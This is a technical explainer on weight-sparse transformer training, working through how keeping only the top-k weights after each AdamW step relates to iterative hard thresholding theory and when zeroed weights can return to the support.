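# Keeping only the largest weights after every optimizer step in sparse transformer training

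## The training step and its terms

Most parameters of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, are weights, the entries of its matrices. In an ordinary transformer, almost all weights are nonzero. Weight-sparse training aims to make most of them exactly zero. One way to do this is, after every update, to keep the k weights of largest absolute value in each matrix, set the others to zero, and continue training from the result. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used this method at OpenAI to train small language models on Python code, as reported in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest of these models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The method derives from iterative hard thresholding (IHT), an older sparse optimization method that alternates between taking a gradient step and setting all but the largest entries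 to zero.

### Weights and their gradients

A layer of the network receives a vector of numbers x, the activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word) and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to produce a new vector y:

```
y_i = Σ_j W_ij · x_j
```

The entry W_ij is the strength of the connection from input j to output i. When W_ij is zero, input j has no direct effect on output i.

Training changes the weights to lower a loss L. For a language model, the loss is large when the model assigns low probability to the actual next token. The gradient for one weight, G_ij = ∂L/∂W_ij, is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Plain gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its gradient.

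A weight that sits at zero has a gradient too, and the whole method depends on this. One might expect otherwise, since a connection of strength zero carries no signal. But the gradient measures what would happen if the weight moved. Raise W_ij by a small amount h, and y_i rises by h·x_j. The loss then changes by h·x_j·δ_i, where δ_i = ∂L/∂y_i is the error that backpropagation (the backward pass through the network that computes all gradients) delivers at output i. For a single token, therefore, G_ij = δ_i·x_j. *ResRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derives this identity entry by entry for the output layer. Because a transformer applies the same matrix at every token position, the contributions add up, as *Mind the Approximation* (2026) sets out for linear layers in general and *GradMetaNet* (2025) for the matrices inside attention:

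```
G_ij = Σ_t δ_i(t) · x_j(t)        (t runs over the tokens)
```

Suppose input j has activation 0.5 at one token and 1.0 at the next, and the errors at output i are −0.2 and 0.3. The gradient for the weight from j to i is then (0.5)(−0.2) + (1.0)(0.3) = 0.2. The weight's value does not appear in this sum and affects the gradient only through the forward pass, which changes the errors.

The gradient is zero, however, if the input or the error is zero at every token, or if the tokens' contributions cancel. For example, no error reaches a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, so its incoming weights get no gradient until an outgoing weight becomes nonzero again.

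Experiments can test whether the gradients at zero weights carry useful information. In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2020) trained sparse image classifiers with RigL, a method that periodically drops the smallest weights and opens new connections where the gradient at a zero weight is largest. With 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 at zero, RigL reached 74.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.9% for a method that opens new connections at random. With 90% at zero, the figures were 72.0% and 69.6%.

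### Keeping the k largest entries

The *support* of a matrix is the set of positions at which it is nonzero, and its *L0* is the size of that set. Researchers also give L0 as a fraction of all entries, so that a matrix with an L0 of 1% has 99 zeros in every 100 places. *Top-k magnitude projection*, written T_k below, is the operation that brings a matrix down to a chosen L0:

```
T_k(W)_ij = W_ij   if |W_ij| is among the k largest magnitudes in W
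          = 0      otherwise
```

The *threshold* τ is the smallest magnitude kept, which is the k-th largest in the matrix. It depends on k and the current weights rather than being set directly, so it changes as the weights change.

T_k is a projection in the geometric sense because it maps W to the nearest matrix with at most k nonzero entries. The squared distance between W and T_k(W) is the sum of the squares of the discarded entries, so discarding the entries smallest in magnitude minimizes it. However, the nearest matrix does not necessarily have the lowest loss, because the projection ignores how active each input is. A small weight on a very active input may affect the model's output more than a larger weight on an input that is rarely active.

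A matrix of nine entries with k = 3 shows the operation at work. The left-hand matrix holds the weights at the start of a step, the middle one holds them after the optimizer's update, and the right-hand one after the projection:

```
   before the step           after the update          after T_3

  0.48   0      0          0.47  −0.01   0.02        0.47   0      0
  0     −0.31   0          0.01  −0.33   0.03        0     −0.33   0.03
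  0      0      0.04      −0.02   0.01   0.02        0      0      0
```

The update makes all nine entries nonzero. The three largest magnitudes are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.03, so the threshold is 0.03. The last entry of the second row, previously zero, joins the support, and the last entry of the third row, previously 0.04, leaves it. The top right entry moved from 0 to 0.02, which is below the threshold, so it is set back to exactly zero and the matrix contains no record of the change. The squared distance between the middle and right-hand matrices is 0.0015, the smallest that any choice of three positions can give.

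The third row is now empty, so output 3 receives nothing through this matrix. This can happen because the budget applies to the whole matrix. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) tested a variant with a budget for each row. After every AdamW update, this variant keeps the three largest entries of a row and then rescales the row to a fixed length. Gao and colleagues instead rank all the entries of a matrix together, with the same L0 fraction for every matrix, and add a rule that keeps a few weights for each neuron so that none is left empty.

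### The AdamW update

The optimizer in OpenAI's recipe is AdamW. It is a variant of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced as a way of giving each weight a step size of its own. Adam stores two numbers for every weight besides the weight itself. The *first moment* m is a running average of the gradient, and the *second moment* v is a running average of its square. With g for the current gradient of one weight w and t for the number of the step, the update is:

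```
m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁^t)
v̂ = v / (1 − β₂^t)

w ← (1 − η·λ)·w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

The constants β₁ and β₂, both slightly below 1, control how slowly past gradients fade from the averages. At β₁ = 0.9, a gradient's contribution to the first moment shrinks by a tenth with each later step. Both moments start at zero, so they would be too small early in training without the division in the third and fourth lines.

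The learning rate η sets the scale of the step. Ignoring ε, multiplying all of a weight's gradients by 100 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 100, so the step stays the same. Kingma and Ba show that the size of the step is at most about η in most circumstances. The step gets shorter when recent gradients disagree. When they alternate in sign, m̂ shrinks towards zero while v̂ does not.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. It also makes the denominator nearly constant for a weight whose gradients are much smaller than ε, so the step becomes roughly proportional to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent. This hardly ever matters at the usual value of 10⁻⁸, but Gao and colleagues use 0.1.

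The factor (1 − η·λ) applies weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero at a rate set by λ. Common software had included this shrinkage in the gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, applied it directly to the weight instead, and the W in AdamW refers to this separation. Their formula does not multiply λ by the learning rate, but the widely used PyTorch library does, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes. The form above follows the PyTorch convention, and *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) gives the same form. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, decay reduces a weight by 0.01% at each step.

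For a weight at zero, the decay term is zero, so only the ratio of the moments can move it. AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient, so the moments contain only gradients of the loss. If decay were part of the gradient, the first moment for a weight that had just reached zero would still include decay from when the weight was nonzero.

### One full step

With these parts the training step of Gao and colleagues looks as follows, leaving out measures that serve only to keep training stable:

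```
Given: sparse weight matrices W; moments m and v for every entry,
       zero or not; a budget k for each matrix; step number t

1. Forward pass.   Run a batch of text through the model with the
                   sparse W and compute the loss L.
2. Dense gradient. For every matrix compute G = ∂L/∂W at all
                   positions, including those where W is zero.
3. Moments.        For every entry:
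                   m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·G
                   v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·G²
4. Weight update.  For every entry:
                   U ← (1 − η·λ)·W − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
5. Projection.     For every matrix: W ← T_k(U).
                   Leave m and v as they are.
6. Next step.      t ← t + 1; lower k if the schedule says so.
```

Only line 5, and the schedule in line 6 that supplies its value of k, differ from ordinary training. Gao and colleagues state that they keep the gradients and moments dense, as in the standard implementation. The model is therefore sparse whenever it processes text, but the computations that update its weights are dense. The schedule, called *L0 annealing*, starts k at the full size of the matrix and gradually lowers it to its target, so the network starts dense and becomes sparser.

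The matrix U exists only between lines 4 and 5. Line 5 sets every entry below the threshold to zero, discarding its update from line 4, so that entry starts the next step at zero. Some other methods keep a *dense copy*, a full set of weights that continues to accumulate updates while the forward pass uses only the largest. This method does not, so the only information about a zeroed weight that carries over to the next step is its moments.

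Two more familiar methods remove weights only once. Pruning after training projects a dense model once it is fully trained. By then the surviving weights have adjusted to the presence of the others, so the model loses accuracy that further training must recover. Training with a fixed mask sets the support at the start and never revises it. SNIP, for example, scores each weight of the untrained network by the product of its value and its gradient and keeps the highest scores. This takes little compute, but it fixes the support when there is almost no information to base it on. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Evci and colleagues, the dense network reached 76.8% accuracy. With 90% of weights at zero, a random fixed mask reached 65.8%, SNIP 67.2%, and RigL, which moves its support during training, 72.0%. RigL revises its support every hundred steps and by a different rule, so these figures are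 evidence for moving the support in general, not for top-k projection in particular.

Top-k on activations, used in the language model of *Sparse Transformer* (2026), is a different operation. For each token, it zeroes all but the largest neuron outputs, and it removes no weights. OpenAI's sparse models also use a mild form of it.

### Why researchers want few nonzero weights

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, which is hard in a dense network because each neuron has too many connections to follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts the number in the thousands and aims for a few dozen. A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Each coordinate of this vector is called a channel. In a dense model with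 2,048 channels, a neuron reads from all of them. If one weight in a hundred survives, it reads from about 20 on average and writes to about as few, so a person can examine its connections one by one. Gao and colleagues also argue that the constraint changes what the model learns, because spreading one concept over many channels would use too many of its limited connections. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant leaves even fewer connections for each neuron. The hope is that the *circuit* for a task, the small part of the model that suffices to perform it, becomes small enough to read in full. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the drawbacks are weaker task performance and much more computation in training. Small circuits may also misrepresent the model. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that,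 in independently trained models of this kind, some extracted circuits worked differently from the models they came from.

### Two questions for the evidence

Projecting at every step makes sense only if the support, the set of nonzero weights, can change to correct earlier mistakes. If zeroed weights rarely return, the method is gradual pruning that wastes a lot of computation on dense gradients for those weights. The first question is therefore whether a zeroed weight can return, and how often it does.

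Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2016) warned in *Training Skinny Deep Neural Networks with Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods* that if one thresholds after every update, the weights cut first will probably stay cut, because one update changes magnitudes so little. They put the change in the set of cut connections from one thresholding to the next at about 0.01%, and chose instead to train all weights freely for many epochs (passes through the training data) between cuts. A smaller change is expected when thresholdings are only one update apart, and 0.01% per step could add up to a large turnover over tens of thousands of steps, unless the same few weights near the threshold keep swapping places. Jin and colleagues also expected thresholding at every iteration to make a deep network diverge, but OpenAI's models did not. That success does not prove that cut weights return, because L0 annealing starts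 from a dense network, and a good set of nonzero weights could emerge from elimination alone.

The choice of optimizer may also affect whether a zeroed weight can return. The weight has to move from zero past the threshold in a single update, or the projection sets it back to zero. Plain gradient descent changes the weight by the learning rate times its current gradient, so a weight with small gradients is unlikely to return. Adam divides by the typical size of the weight's own gradients, so small gradients need not produce small updates. Its first moment also includes gradients from earlier steps, even those at which the projection zeroed the weight. Optimizers do affect which weights end up large. In *HORST* (2026), a GPT-2 model trained with an AdamW variant that favours sparse solutions predicted text better after pruning than one trained with ordinary AdamW. However, that experiment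 pruned a finished dense model, so it doesn't show how an optimizer affects a weight that the projection zeroes again at every step.

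## What convergence theory says about iterative hard thresholding

Mathematicians have worked out exactly when a zeroed weight returns if the training step uses plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, and have proved that this version of the procedure converges. Most of the assumptions behind the convergence proofs fail for a transformer, but the rule for when a weight returns follows from the arithmetic of a single step and doesn't depend on these assumptions.

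### From sparse signals to general losses

IHT comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Let w be an unknown signal with at most k nonzero entries. An instrument records z = A·w + e, where A is a known matrix with fewer rows than columns and e is noise. Infinitely many signals fit such measurements, but perhaps only one sparse signal does. To find it, Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, start from zero and repeat one line:

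```
w ← T_k( w + Aᵀ(z − A·w) )
```

The term Aᵀ(z − A·w) is the negative gradient of the squared error ½‖z − A·w‖², so this is a gradient step of size 1 followed by top-k magnitude projection. In earlier work the same two researchers had proved that the procedure converges to a *fixed point*, a vector that the step leaves unchanged. The 2008 paper shows that it gets close to the true signal if A has the restricted isometry property. In plain words, A must nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector, so that two clearly different sparse signals never produce almost the same measurements. In symbols, for some ρ below 1/8:

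```
(1 − ρ)·‖w‖² ≤ ‖A·w‖² ≤ ‖w‖²     for every w with at most 3k nonzero entries
```

The number 3k appears because the proof involves three k-sparse vectors at once: the true signal, the current estimate and the next one. Under this condition the error after t steps, for a signal with at most k nonzero entries, is at most

```
2^(−t)·‖w‖ + 4·‖e‖
```

The first term halves with every step, and the second is a floor set by the noise. Without noise the estimate converges to the true signal, so any entry that the projection cuts by mistake must return. This behaviour would be desirable in a neural network, but the guarantee depends on a property that, as Blumensath and Davies note, nobody can in general verify for a given matrix. Engineers get around this by choosing the measurements at random, since a large enough random matrix has the property with high probability. They can't do the same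 in a network, because the data and the other weights determine how each weight affects the loss.

For losses other than squared error, two bounds on curvature take the place of restricted isometry. *Restricted strong convexity* is a lower bound a and *restricted smoothness* an upper bound b, both of which need to hold only between sparse points. With g for the gradient of the loss L at w, the definitions in *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) amount to:

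```
(a/2)·‖u − w‖² ≤ L(u) − L(w) − g·(u − w) ≤ (b/2)·‖u − w‖²     for all sparse u and w
```

The middle expression is the gap between the loss at u and a straight-line extrapolation from w. The ratio b/a is the condition number, which is large when the loss is steeply curved in some sparse directions and almost flat in others. For squared error, the middle expression equals ½‖A(u − w)‖², so restricted isometry is a special case. Blumensath and Davies's limit of 1/8 then implies a condition number below 8/7, which means nearly equal curvature in every sparse direction. *On Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for High-dimensional M-Estimation* (2014) removed this restriction by setting k larger than the number of nonzero entries in the solution sought. The guarantee then holds even for a badly conditioned loss, but it requires more nonzero weights.

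### When a zeroed weight returns under gradient descent

What can be proved without any convexity? Beck and Eldar (2012), in *Sparsity Constrained Nonlinear Optimization*, answer this by describing the points at which IHT stops. Take a weight vector w with exactly k nonzero entries, the smallest of which has magnitude τ, the threshold. A gradient step of size η turns each entry into U_i = w_i − η·g_i. The projection gives back the original w in just one situation. Every entry on the support must come through with its value unchanged, so its gradient must be zero. Every entry off the support starts from zero and moves to −η·g_j, so this move must not be larger than the smallest entry already there. The fixed-point condition is therefore:

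```
g_i = 0             wherever w_i ≠ 0
η·|g_j| ≤ τ         wherever w_j = 0
```

Conversely, if both lines hold, the old support still contains the k largest entries of U, with their old values, so the projection returns w. (In a tie, the projection may pick either entry.) If w has fewer than k nonzero entries, τ is zero and the whole gradient must be zero. Beck and Eldar call such a point "L-stationary", where their L is 1/η. Damadi and Shen (2022) call it "HT-stable" in *Gradient Properties of Hard Thresholding Operator*, and the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) bases its optimality conditions on it.

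The second line also implies when a zero weight can return. Under plain gradient descent, it enters the support if η·|g_j| exceeds the threshold, and otherwise it goes back to zero. The same rule applies while the other weights are still changing, but with the threshold taken after the update. For example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.01, the gradient's magnitude must exceed 10.

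The projection resets a weight to zero after any step that leaves it too small to keep. A weight that starts at zero is therefore still zero after the gradient has pushed it in the same direction for a thousand steps, if each step moves it only half as far as needed.

### An example with two weights

The smallest case has two weights, a budget of k = 1, and the loss

```
L(w) = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 2)²
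```

With only one nonzero weight allowed, the best choice is (0, 2), where the loss is 0.5. Training starts at (1, 0), where the loss is 2. The first weight is already at its ideal value, so its gradient is zero. The second weight's gradient is −2, so a step of size η moves it from 0 to 2η, which must exceed 1 for it to be kept instead of the first.

```
η = 0.4     weights     after gradient step    after T_1     loss
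step 1      (1, 0)      (1, 0.8)               (1, 0)        2
step 2      (1, 0)      (1, 0.8)               (1, 0)        2
...         unchanged from here on

η = 0.6     weights     after gradient step    after T_1     loss
step 1      (1, 0)      (1, 1.2)               (0, 1.2)      0.82
step 2      (0, 1.2)    (0.6, 1.68)            (0, 1.68)     0.551
step 3      (0, 1.68)   (0.6, 1.872)           (0, 1.872)    0.508
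...         towards                            (0, 2)        0.5
```

At η = 0.4, the second weight reaches 0.8 at every step but is pruned each time, so the loss stays at four times its best possible value. At η = 0.6, the second weight displaces the first immediately. The first weight then reaches 0.6 at each step, but this is below the threshold, which has risen with the second weight. At (0, 2), the first weight would need a step size above 2 to return.

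The example also shows the effect of discarding updates. If the 0.8 were stored in a dense copy while the forward pass still used (1, 0), the second step would add another 0.8 and bring the weight to 1.6, above the threshold.

### Smaller steps create more fixed points

Beck and Eldar point out that under a limit on nonzero weights, whether a point is stationary depends on the step size, unlike in optimization over a convex set. A point whose gradient is zero on its support is a fixed point for all step sizes up to τ divided by the largest gradient magnitude off the support. Lowering the step size η can therefore add fixed points but not remove them. In the two-weight example, (1, 0) is a fixed point for step sizes up to 1/2.

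One might respond by taking larger steps, but the convergence proofs limit them. If b is the upper bound on curvature and η is below 1/b, a step from w to w′ lowers the loss by at least

```
L(w) − L(w′) ≥ ½·(1/η − b)·‖w − w′‖²
```

The loss therefore falls whenever the weights change. Beck and Eldar deduce that every accumulation point of the sequence is a fixed point, and so is the best k-sparse solution. When the loss is smooth, the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough, the falling loss also rules out the divergence that Jin and colleagues feared from thresholding at every iteration.

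A fixed point can still be a poor solution. In one two-variable example from Beck and Eldar, the proofs cover steps up to about 0.021. Steps between 0.0051 and that limit always lead to the optimum, which has a loss of about −5.06. At or below 0.0051, the other support, with a loss of about −0.08, is also a fixed point, and the region of starting points that lead to it grew when they halved the step from 0.004 to 0.002. In another example, two weights have the same ideal value of 1 but different curvature, and the worse choice is a fixed point at every step size the theory permits.

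Damadi and Shen extended the analysis to a step of exactly 1/b and proved a result about escape. Consider a point where the gradient is zero on the support but a zero weight has a gradient large enough to return. However close to such a point IHT starts, it leaves and does not come back. They illustrated this on a squared-error problem with four weights, two of them nonzero, which gives six possible supports. The table takes the weights and gradients that they list for each support and adds the critical step size:

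| Nonzero weights | Smallest nonzero magnitude | Largest gradient at a zero weight | Fixed point for steps up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.033 | 0.392 | 2.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.112 | 0.419 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.018 | 0.384 | 0.046 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.026 | 0.799 | 0.032 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.011 | 0.647 | 0.017 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.0008 | 0.651 | 0.0012 |

The 4,000 runs used a step size of 0.06, at which only the top two supports are fixed points. Every run started near one of the other four supports and had moved to one of the top two after 300 steps. At a step size of 0.01, five of the six supports would have been fixed points, and at 0.001 all six would have been. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which under plain gradient descent would gradually freeze whatever support the network had at that time.

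IHT is weak partly because it compares the size of a zero weight after its first step with the size an established weight has already reached. Beck and Eldar also tested a greedy method that tries every exchange of one weight for another and sets the incoming weight to its best value before comparing losses. On a problem with five weights, two of them nonzero, IHT reached the best support from about a third of 1,000 random starts with either of two step sizes. The greedy method reached it from 813. Trying every exchange is impractical with millions of weights, but the gap indicates how much a one-step comparison can miss.

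### Guarantees with minibatch gradients

Networks train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, so their gradients are noisy. Peste, Iofinova and colleagues (2021), in *AC/DC*, proved a convergence theorem for IHT with such gradients, to justify a training method that alternates long dense and sparse phases. They make four assumptions:

- The minibatch gradient equals the true gradient on average, and its variance is at most σ².
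- There is a sparse minimizer: a w* with at most k* nonzero weights whose loss is as low as that of any weight vector, dense ones included.
- The curvature of the loss is at most b along sparse directions.
- The loss satisfies a concentrated Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which replaces convexity.

The ordinary Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition says that the gradient is large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, so training cannot get stuck on a plateau. The concentrated version requires this of the k* largest gradient entries alone:

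```
‖T_k*(g)‖² ≥ (a/2)·(L(w) − L(w*))     for all w
```

The paper prints the norm without the square, but the standard condition includes the square and the theorem's convergence rate requires it. The stronger version is needed because the projection discards most of a gradient step. If the gradient were spread thinly over all weights, little of its effect would survive the projection.

Under these assumptions, and with a constant C that the theorem leaves unspecified, IHT with budget

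```
k = C·k*·(b/a)²
```

needs on the order of (b/a)·ln((L(w₀) − L(w*))/ε) steps from a start w₀ to bring the expected loss within ε + 16σ²/a of the minimum. The term in σ² is a floor that further training does not lower, though larger batches do.

The proof must account for the fact that projection can undo progress. After a gradient step brings the weights to U, the projection moves them to the nearest k-sparse vector. Since w* is also k-sparse, this move is no longer than the distance from U to w*, so by the triangle inequality the projection at most doubles that distance. If the gradient step had cut the distance to a third, at most two thirds would remain after projection, which is still progress. Real gradient steps usually achieve less, which is why the budget k must exceed k*. For a vector with n nonzero entries, the squared length of the projection's move is at most (n − k)/(n −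 k*) times the squared distance to w*. With n = k + k*, the fraction is k*/k, so a budget of 100 times k* limits the move to a tenth of the distance.

The theorem is consistent with the two-weight example. The minimum of that loss is at (1, 2), which has two nonzero weights, so k* is 2 and the theorem does not cover a budget of 1. Peste and colleagues conclude that when the theorem's assumptions hold, training can find good sparse solutions without a dense copy.

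They also prove a result that assumes neither the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition nor a sparse minimizer, for a variant that optimizes the surviving weights after each projection. It guarantees only a point where no gradient entry is larger than roughly b·R·√k, plus terms for noise and tolerance, where R is the largest weight magnitude. This bound is loose because smoothness alone already limits the change in the gradient between w and the all-zero vector to about the same amount.

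### A test on a small network

In *Learning a Sparse Neural Network using IHT*, Damadi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2024) checked whether the conditions of the 2022 convergence theorem hold when a neural network trains. Under that theorem, IHT converges to a single fixed point if three conditions hold. The curvature of the loss between sparse points must have an upper bound. The set of sparse weight vectors with a loss below any given level must be bounded, so that the weights cannot grow without limit. And no two fixed points may have the same loss.

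Their network has one layer and 15 parameters, and it classifies iris flowers into three species from four measurements. For each budget from 1 to 14 nonzero parameters, they ran 1,000 experiments with different random data splits, starting values and starting supports, using plain gradient descent with full gradients. They also trained 1,000 dense networks for comparison. With larger budgets, the training loss settled around 0.05, the level at which they stopped training, and raising the budget above 11 did not change it. Test accuracy was almost constant above five nonzero parameters. In one run shown in detail, with seven nonzero parameters, the final support differs from the random initial one, so some weights did return from zero. The gradients at the end of that run are near zero everywhere, so the fixed-point condition holds.

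The study is weaker as a check of the assumptions. To set the step size, Damadi and colleagues estimated the curvature bound by sampling pairs of nearby sparse weight vectors and taking the largest ratio of gradient change to weight change. The largest ratio in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum, so this is not the conservative upper bound they present it as. They argue that the weights cannot grow without bound because common loss functions are bounded, but cross-entropy is unbounded, and a bounded loss would not guarantee bounded weights anyway. They also assume, without justification, that no two fixed points have the same loss.

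### The assumptions and a transformer

A transformer's architecture violates this last assumption. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight vector but not the function the network computes. The loss, magnitudes and gradients stay the same, so if the original vector was a fixed point, the swapped one is too. The one-layer iris network has no hidden neurons to swap, so it could not reveal this problem. Damadi and Shen offer an alternative assumption, that every fixed point is isolated from the others. This also fails in a standard attention layer, because scaling a coordinate of the queries up and the same coordinate of the keys down can leave every attention score unchanged, which produces a continuous line of equivalent solutions. Without these assumptions, the theory still guarantees that any accumulation point is a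 fixed point, but not that training settles at one.

The bound on curvature matters more, because every permitted step size depends on it. Beck and Eldar note that no global bound exists even for squared errors of quadratic measurements, because the loss contains fourth powers of the unknowns. A transformer multiplies the weights of successive layers together, so its curvature also grows without limit as the weights grow. A bound can exist if the weights stay within a bounded region, but nobody training a language model knows its value or uses it to set the learning rate.

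The theorem assumes that the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition holds for all weight vectors, which is false for a transformer. If every weight matrix in a transformer without biases is zero, all activations are zero and no error flows back, so every gradient is zero even though the loss is far from its minimum. The condition might still hold in the region that training passes through. Peste and colleagues cite evidence that a few coordinates carry most of the gradient in real networks, which supports the "concentrated" part of the condition but does not show that a large loss always comes with a large gradient.

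The assumption of a sparse minimizer is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's models. Peste and colleagues justify it by citing the finding that large networks contain small subnetworks that train equally well. But the theorem requires a minimizer far sparser than the budget. At a condition number of 10, the budget k must be 100·C times k*, the number of nonzero weights in the minimizer. If C were 1, a model with one weight in a thousand nonzero would need an equally good solution with one in a hundred thousand. This is implausible because weight-sparse language models already perform worse than dense ones at their actual budgets.

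L0 annealing raises a separate difficulty because all these theorems keep k fixed. Each reduction of k removes weights that the current loss depends on, so the loss can rise, and the inequality that guarantees a decrease does not cover that step. The reduction also raises the threshold, so a zero weight needs a larger gradient to return. Once k reaches its target, results that allow any sparse starting point could apply to the remaining training, and annealing can be seen as a way of choosing that starting point for IHT.

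It can be a good way. In the two-weight example, training with k = 2 leads to (1, 2). Lowering k to 1 then keeps the larger weight and gives (0, 2), the best solution, whether the step size is 0.4 or 0.6. Nothing has to return. But a small change to the loss reverses the outcome:

```
L(w) = 4(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 2)²
```

The dense minimum is again (1, 2), and the projection again keeps the second weight, but this now leaves a loss of 4, while keeping the first would leave 2. In a network, the first weight would be one with a very active input. At (0, 2) the first weight's gradient is −8 and the threshold is 2, so this weight returns only if the step size η exceeds 0.25. The curvature here is 8, which limits the step size the theory allows to 0.125, so plain gradient descent cannot correct the mistake annealing has made.

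Gao and colleagues give each matrix its own budget, whereas the theorems rank all weights together, but this difference is harmless. Beck and Eldar's proof that the loss falls uses only the fact that the projection finds the nearest permitted point, and projecting each matrix separately finds the nearest point that satisfies all the budgets. The fixed-point condition then applies to each matrix with its own threshold. The argument does not extend as directly to the additional rule that keeps a few weights for every neuron.

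### What carries over to Adam

The theorems concern gradient steps, either exact or noisy, and the proof of decreasing loss depends on this in a specific way. A gradient step followed by projection is equivalent to minimizing a quadratic approximation of the loss over all k-sparse vectors u:

```
L(w) + g·(u − w) + (1/2η)·‖u − w‖²
```

If η is at most 1/b, the approximation is never below the true loss, so a step that lowers the approximation also lowers the true loss. The last term has the same coefficient for every weight, but Adam in effect gives each weight its own step size, η_i = η/(√v̂_i + ε). If we ignore momentum and weight decay and hold these step sizes fixed, setting entry i of the updated weights U to zero raises the matching approximation by U_i²/(2η_i). Minimizing that approximation would require keeping the entries with the largest |U_i|/√η_i, whereas top-k magnitude projection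 keeps those with the largest |U_i|.

The two rankings can disagree. Suppose one weight has an updated value of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01, and another has an updated value of 0.02 and a step size of 0.0001. Zeroing the first raises the approximate loss by 0.045 and zeroing the second raises it by 2, but the projection zeroes the second because its value is smaller. The guarantee that the loss never rises therefore fails even under ideal conditions. It holds only if the step sizes are nearly equal, as they would be if Gao and colleagues' large ε of 0.1 dominated the denominators.

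Adam's momentum also violates an assumption of Peste and colleagues' theorem, which requires the update to equal the current gradient on average. Adam's first moment mixes in gradients from earlier weights and earlier supports. In their experiments, Peste and colleagues set the momentum to zero whenever pruned weights became trainable again, because the stored values were out of date.

The facts about the projection carry over to Adam because they do not depend on how the optimizer arrived at U. T_k still finds the nearest k-sparse point, and setting k larger than k* still limits how far it moves the weights. The rule for when a zeroed weight returns also holds, with the size of Adam's update, η·|m̂|/(√v̂ + ε), in place of η·|g|.

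## What Adam's update rule implies for zeroed weights

Gao and colleagues leave the gradients and moments dense, so the AdamW formula is enough to work out when a zeroed weight can return. These results are deduced rather than measured, and some require assumptions about the size of the weights and gradients in a real run.

### What remains after the projection cuts a weight

Suppose a weight has settled at 0.03, its best value given the other weights. L0 annealing then raises the threshold to 0.031, so the projection sets the weight to zero. Only Adam's two moments still hold information about the weight's past, and it fades quickly. At OpenAI's settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the first moment reflects roughly the last 10 gradients and the second roughly the last 20.

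The gradient responds to the removal, however. It was close to zero while the weight sat at its best value, and now it points steadily back towards 0.03. If both moments were near zero beforehand and ε is negligible, the size of the update n steps later, in multiples of the learning rate η, is

```
(1 − 0.9^n) / √(1 − 0.95^n)
```

This gives 0.45 at the first step, 0.86 at the fifth, 1.10 at the twentieth and 1.00 at the hundredth. At η = 0.001, the weight therefore never gets beyond 0.0011 before the projection sets it back to zero, but it would have to pass 0.031 to be kept. Without the projection, Adam would reach 0.031 in about 30 steps.

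Adam's first moment is a moving average of gradients, not a sum, so a thousand consistent gradients produce no larger an update to a zeroed weight than a hundred do. The average smooths the gradient over a few steps, but it does not accumulate the updates that the projection discards.

### The return condition and its ceiling

A zeroed weight returns when Adam's update alone carries it past the threshold τ:

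```
η · |m̂| / (√v̂ + ε)  >  τ
```

The one exception in OpenAI's recipe is that Gao and colleagues avoid cuts that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values. If a neuron has only four left, a zero weight presumably only has to become larger in magnitude than the smallest of them, and that value may be far below the threshold for the matrix.

Elsewhere, the left-hand side has an upper limit that no sequence of gradients can exceed. Write g(s) for the gradient s steps ago. After long training, when the corrections for the moments' start at zero no longer matter,

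```
m = (1 − β₁) · Σ β₁^s · g(s)
v = (1 − β₂) · Σ β₂^s · g(s)²
```

Each term of the first sum is the product of (β₁/√β₂)^s and (√β₂)^s·g(s). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the one sum of squares times the square root of the other:

```
|m| ≤ (1 − β₁) · √( Σ (β₁²/β₂)^s ) · √( Σ β₂^s · g(s)² )

|m| / √v  ≤  (1 − β₁) / √( (1 − β₂) · (1 − β₁²/β₂) )
```

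With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.165. If the threshold is more than 1.165 times the learning rate, no zeroed weight can return under the ordinary rule, however useful it would be. A positive ε lowers this limit, and so does Adam's bias correction during roughly the first hundred steps.

How close a weight gets to the ceiling depends on the pattern of its gradients:

| Recent gradients of the zero weight | Update in multiples of η, with ε negligible |
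|---|---|
| Same sign, each 5.6% larger than the last | 1.165 |
| Constant, after starting 20 steps ago | 1.10 |
| Constant for a long time | 1.00 |
| One isolated gradient, at the step when it arrives | 0.45 |
| Independent and random, with mean zero | typically 0.23 |
| Equal in size, alternating in sign | 0.05 |

A connection from a rarely active input normally receives isolated gradients. With Kingma and Ba's default β₂ of 0.999, an isolated gradient would move the weight by 3.16 times the learning rate, and the ceiling would be 7.27 times. OpenAI's value of 0.95 makes the second moment react faster to a sudden large gradient, which makes it harder for these connections to return.

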